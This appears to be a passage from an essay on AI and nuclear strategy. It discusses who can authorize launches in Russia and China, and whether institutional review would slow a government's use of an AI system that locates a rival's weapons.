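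The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff might have to agree to a Russian launch, but the president appoints both, and the invasion of Ukraine suggests they might be too afraid to refuse. Three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin questioned his senior officials on television about recognizing two breakaway regions. When the head of the foreign intelligence service hesitated, Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he gave the expected answer. Russia then attacked with far too few troops for the country it meant to control.

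The evidence on China is thinner and partly contradictory. Singer says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, while the 2004 Chinese military text leaves this open. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only mild evidence of restraint, because the most secret projects might not appear in such requests, and a request for software to find American submarines would not have to mention nuclear decisions.

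Purges could make Xi more or less willing to trust a strike planned by AI. In 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. American intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. A leader who had discovered this might distrust any promise that a complicated strike would work. He might also trust an AI's assessment over his generals' reports, especially if the remaining generals were too frightened to challenge it.

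### How long institutions would take

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy argues that governments would be slow to use even a sudden breakthrough. They would have to test the new capability, rewrite military doctrine and change how their bureaucracies work. Planners would have to prepare thousands of steps with no room for error and without provoking the rival into attacking first. Leaders might also want some sign that the public would see the strike as legitimate. He says nobody can know how long this would take, and expects it to vary greatly between countries and leaders.

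The atomic bomb is a difficult case for this argument. The United States tested the plutonium design on 16 July 1945 and dropped a bomb of that design on Nagasaki 24 days later, on 9 August. The institutions had done their slow work before the test. In April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman became president, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told him in a memo that a special air unit was already trained and about to go overseas. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan.

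A government that expected AI to find a rival's weapons could write the guidance, train the crews and settle the legal arguments years before the system was good enough. If the breakthrough was only in analyzing existing intelligence, the government would need no new missiles either. The remaining delay would come mostly from deciding whether to believe the system, and officials who had spent years preparing for its success might not be the best people to decide that.

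Some of that caution depends on rules that leaders can set aside. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defense secretary waive its senior review of a new autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. Strategic Command has worked for decades to plan new strike options faster, and AI could speed up the planning further. Once a machine can draft the plan in an hour, review by lawyers and analysts will be the slowest step, and a president in a crisis would be under pressure to rush it.

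Rivalry could have the same effect more gradually. If Washington thought Beijing was about to acquire a similar system, each month of review would seem to reduce the US advantage. Fearing a rival's strike, leaders would then require less confidence in the plan, and officials would have less time to check whether that confidence was justified.

That pressure would be weaker if the rival had not noticed the breakthrough, which Winter-Levy thinks is possible when AI only improves the analysis of intelligence. A government with such a secret advantage could review the plan at length, as long as nothing leaked. But each additional reviewer would make a leak more likely, so even a patient president might stop asking for second opinions.
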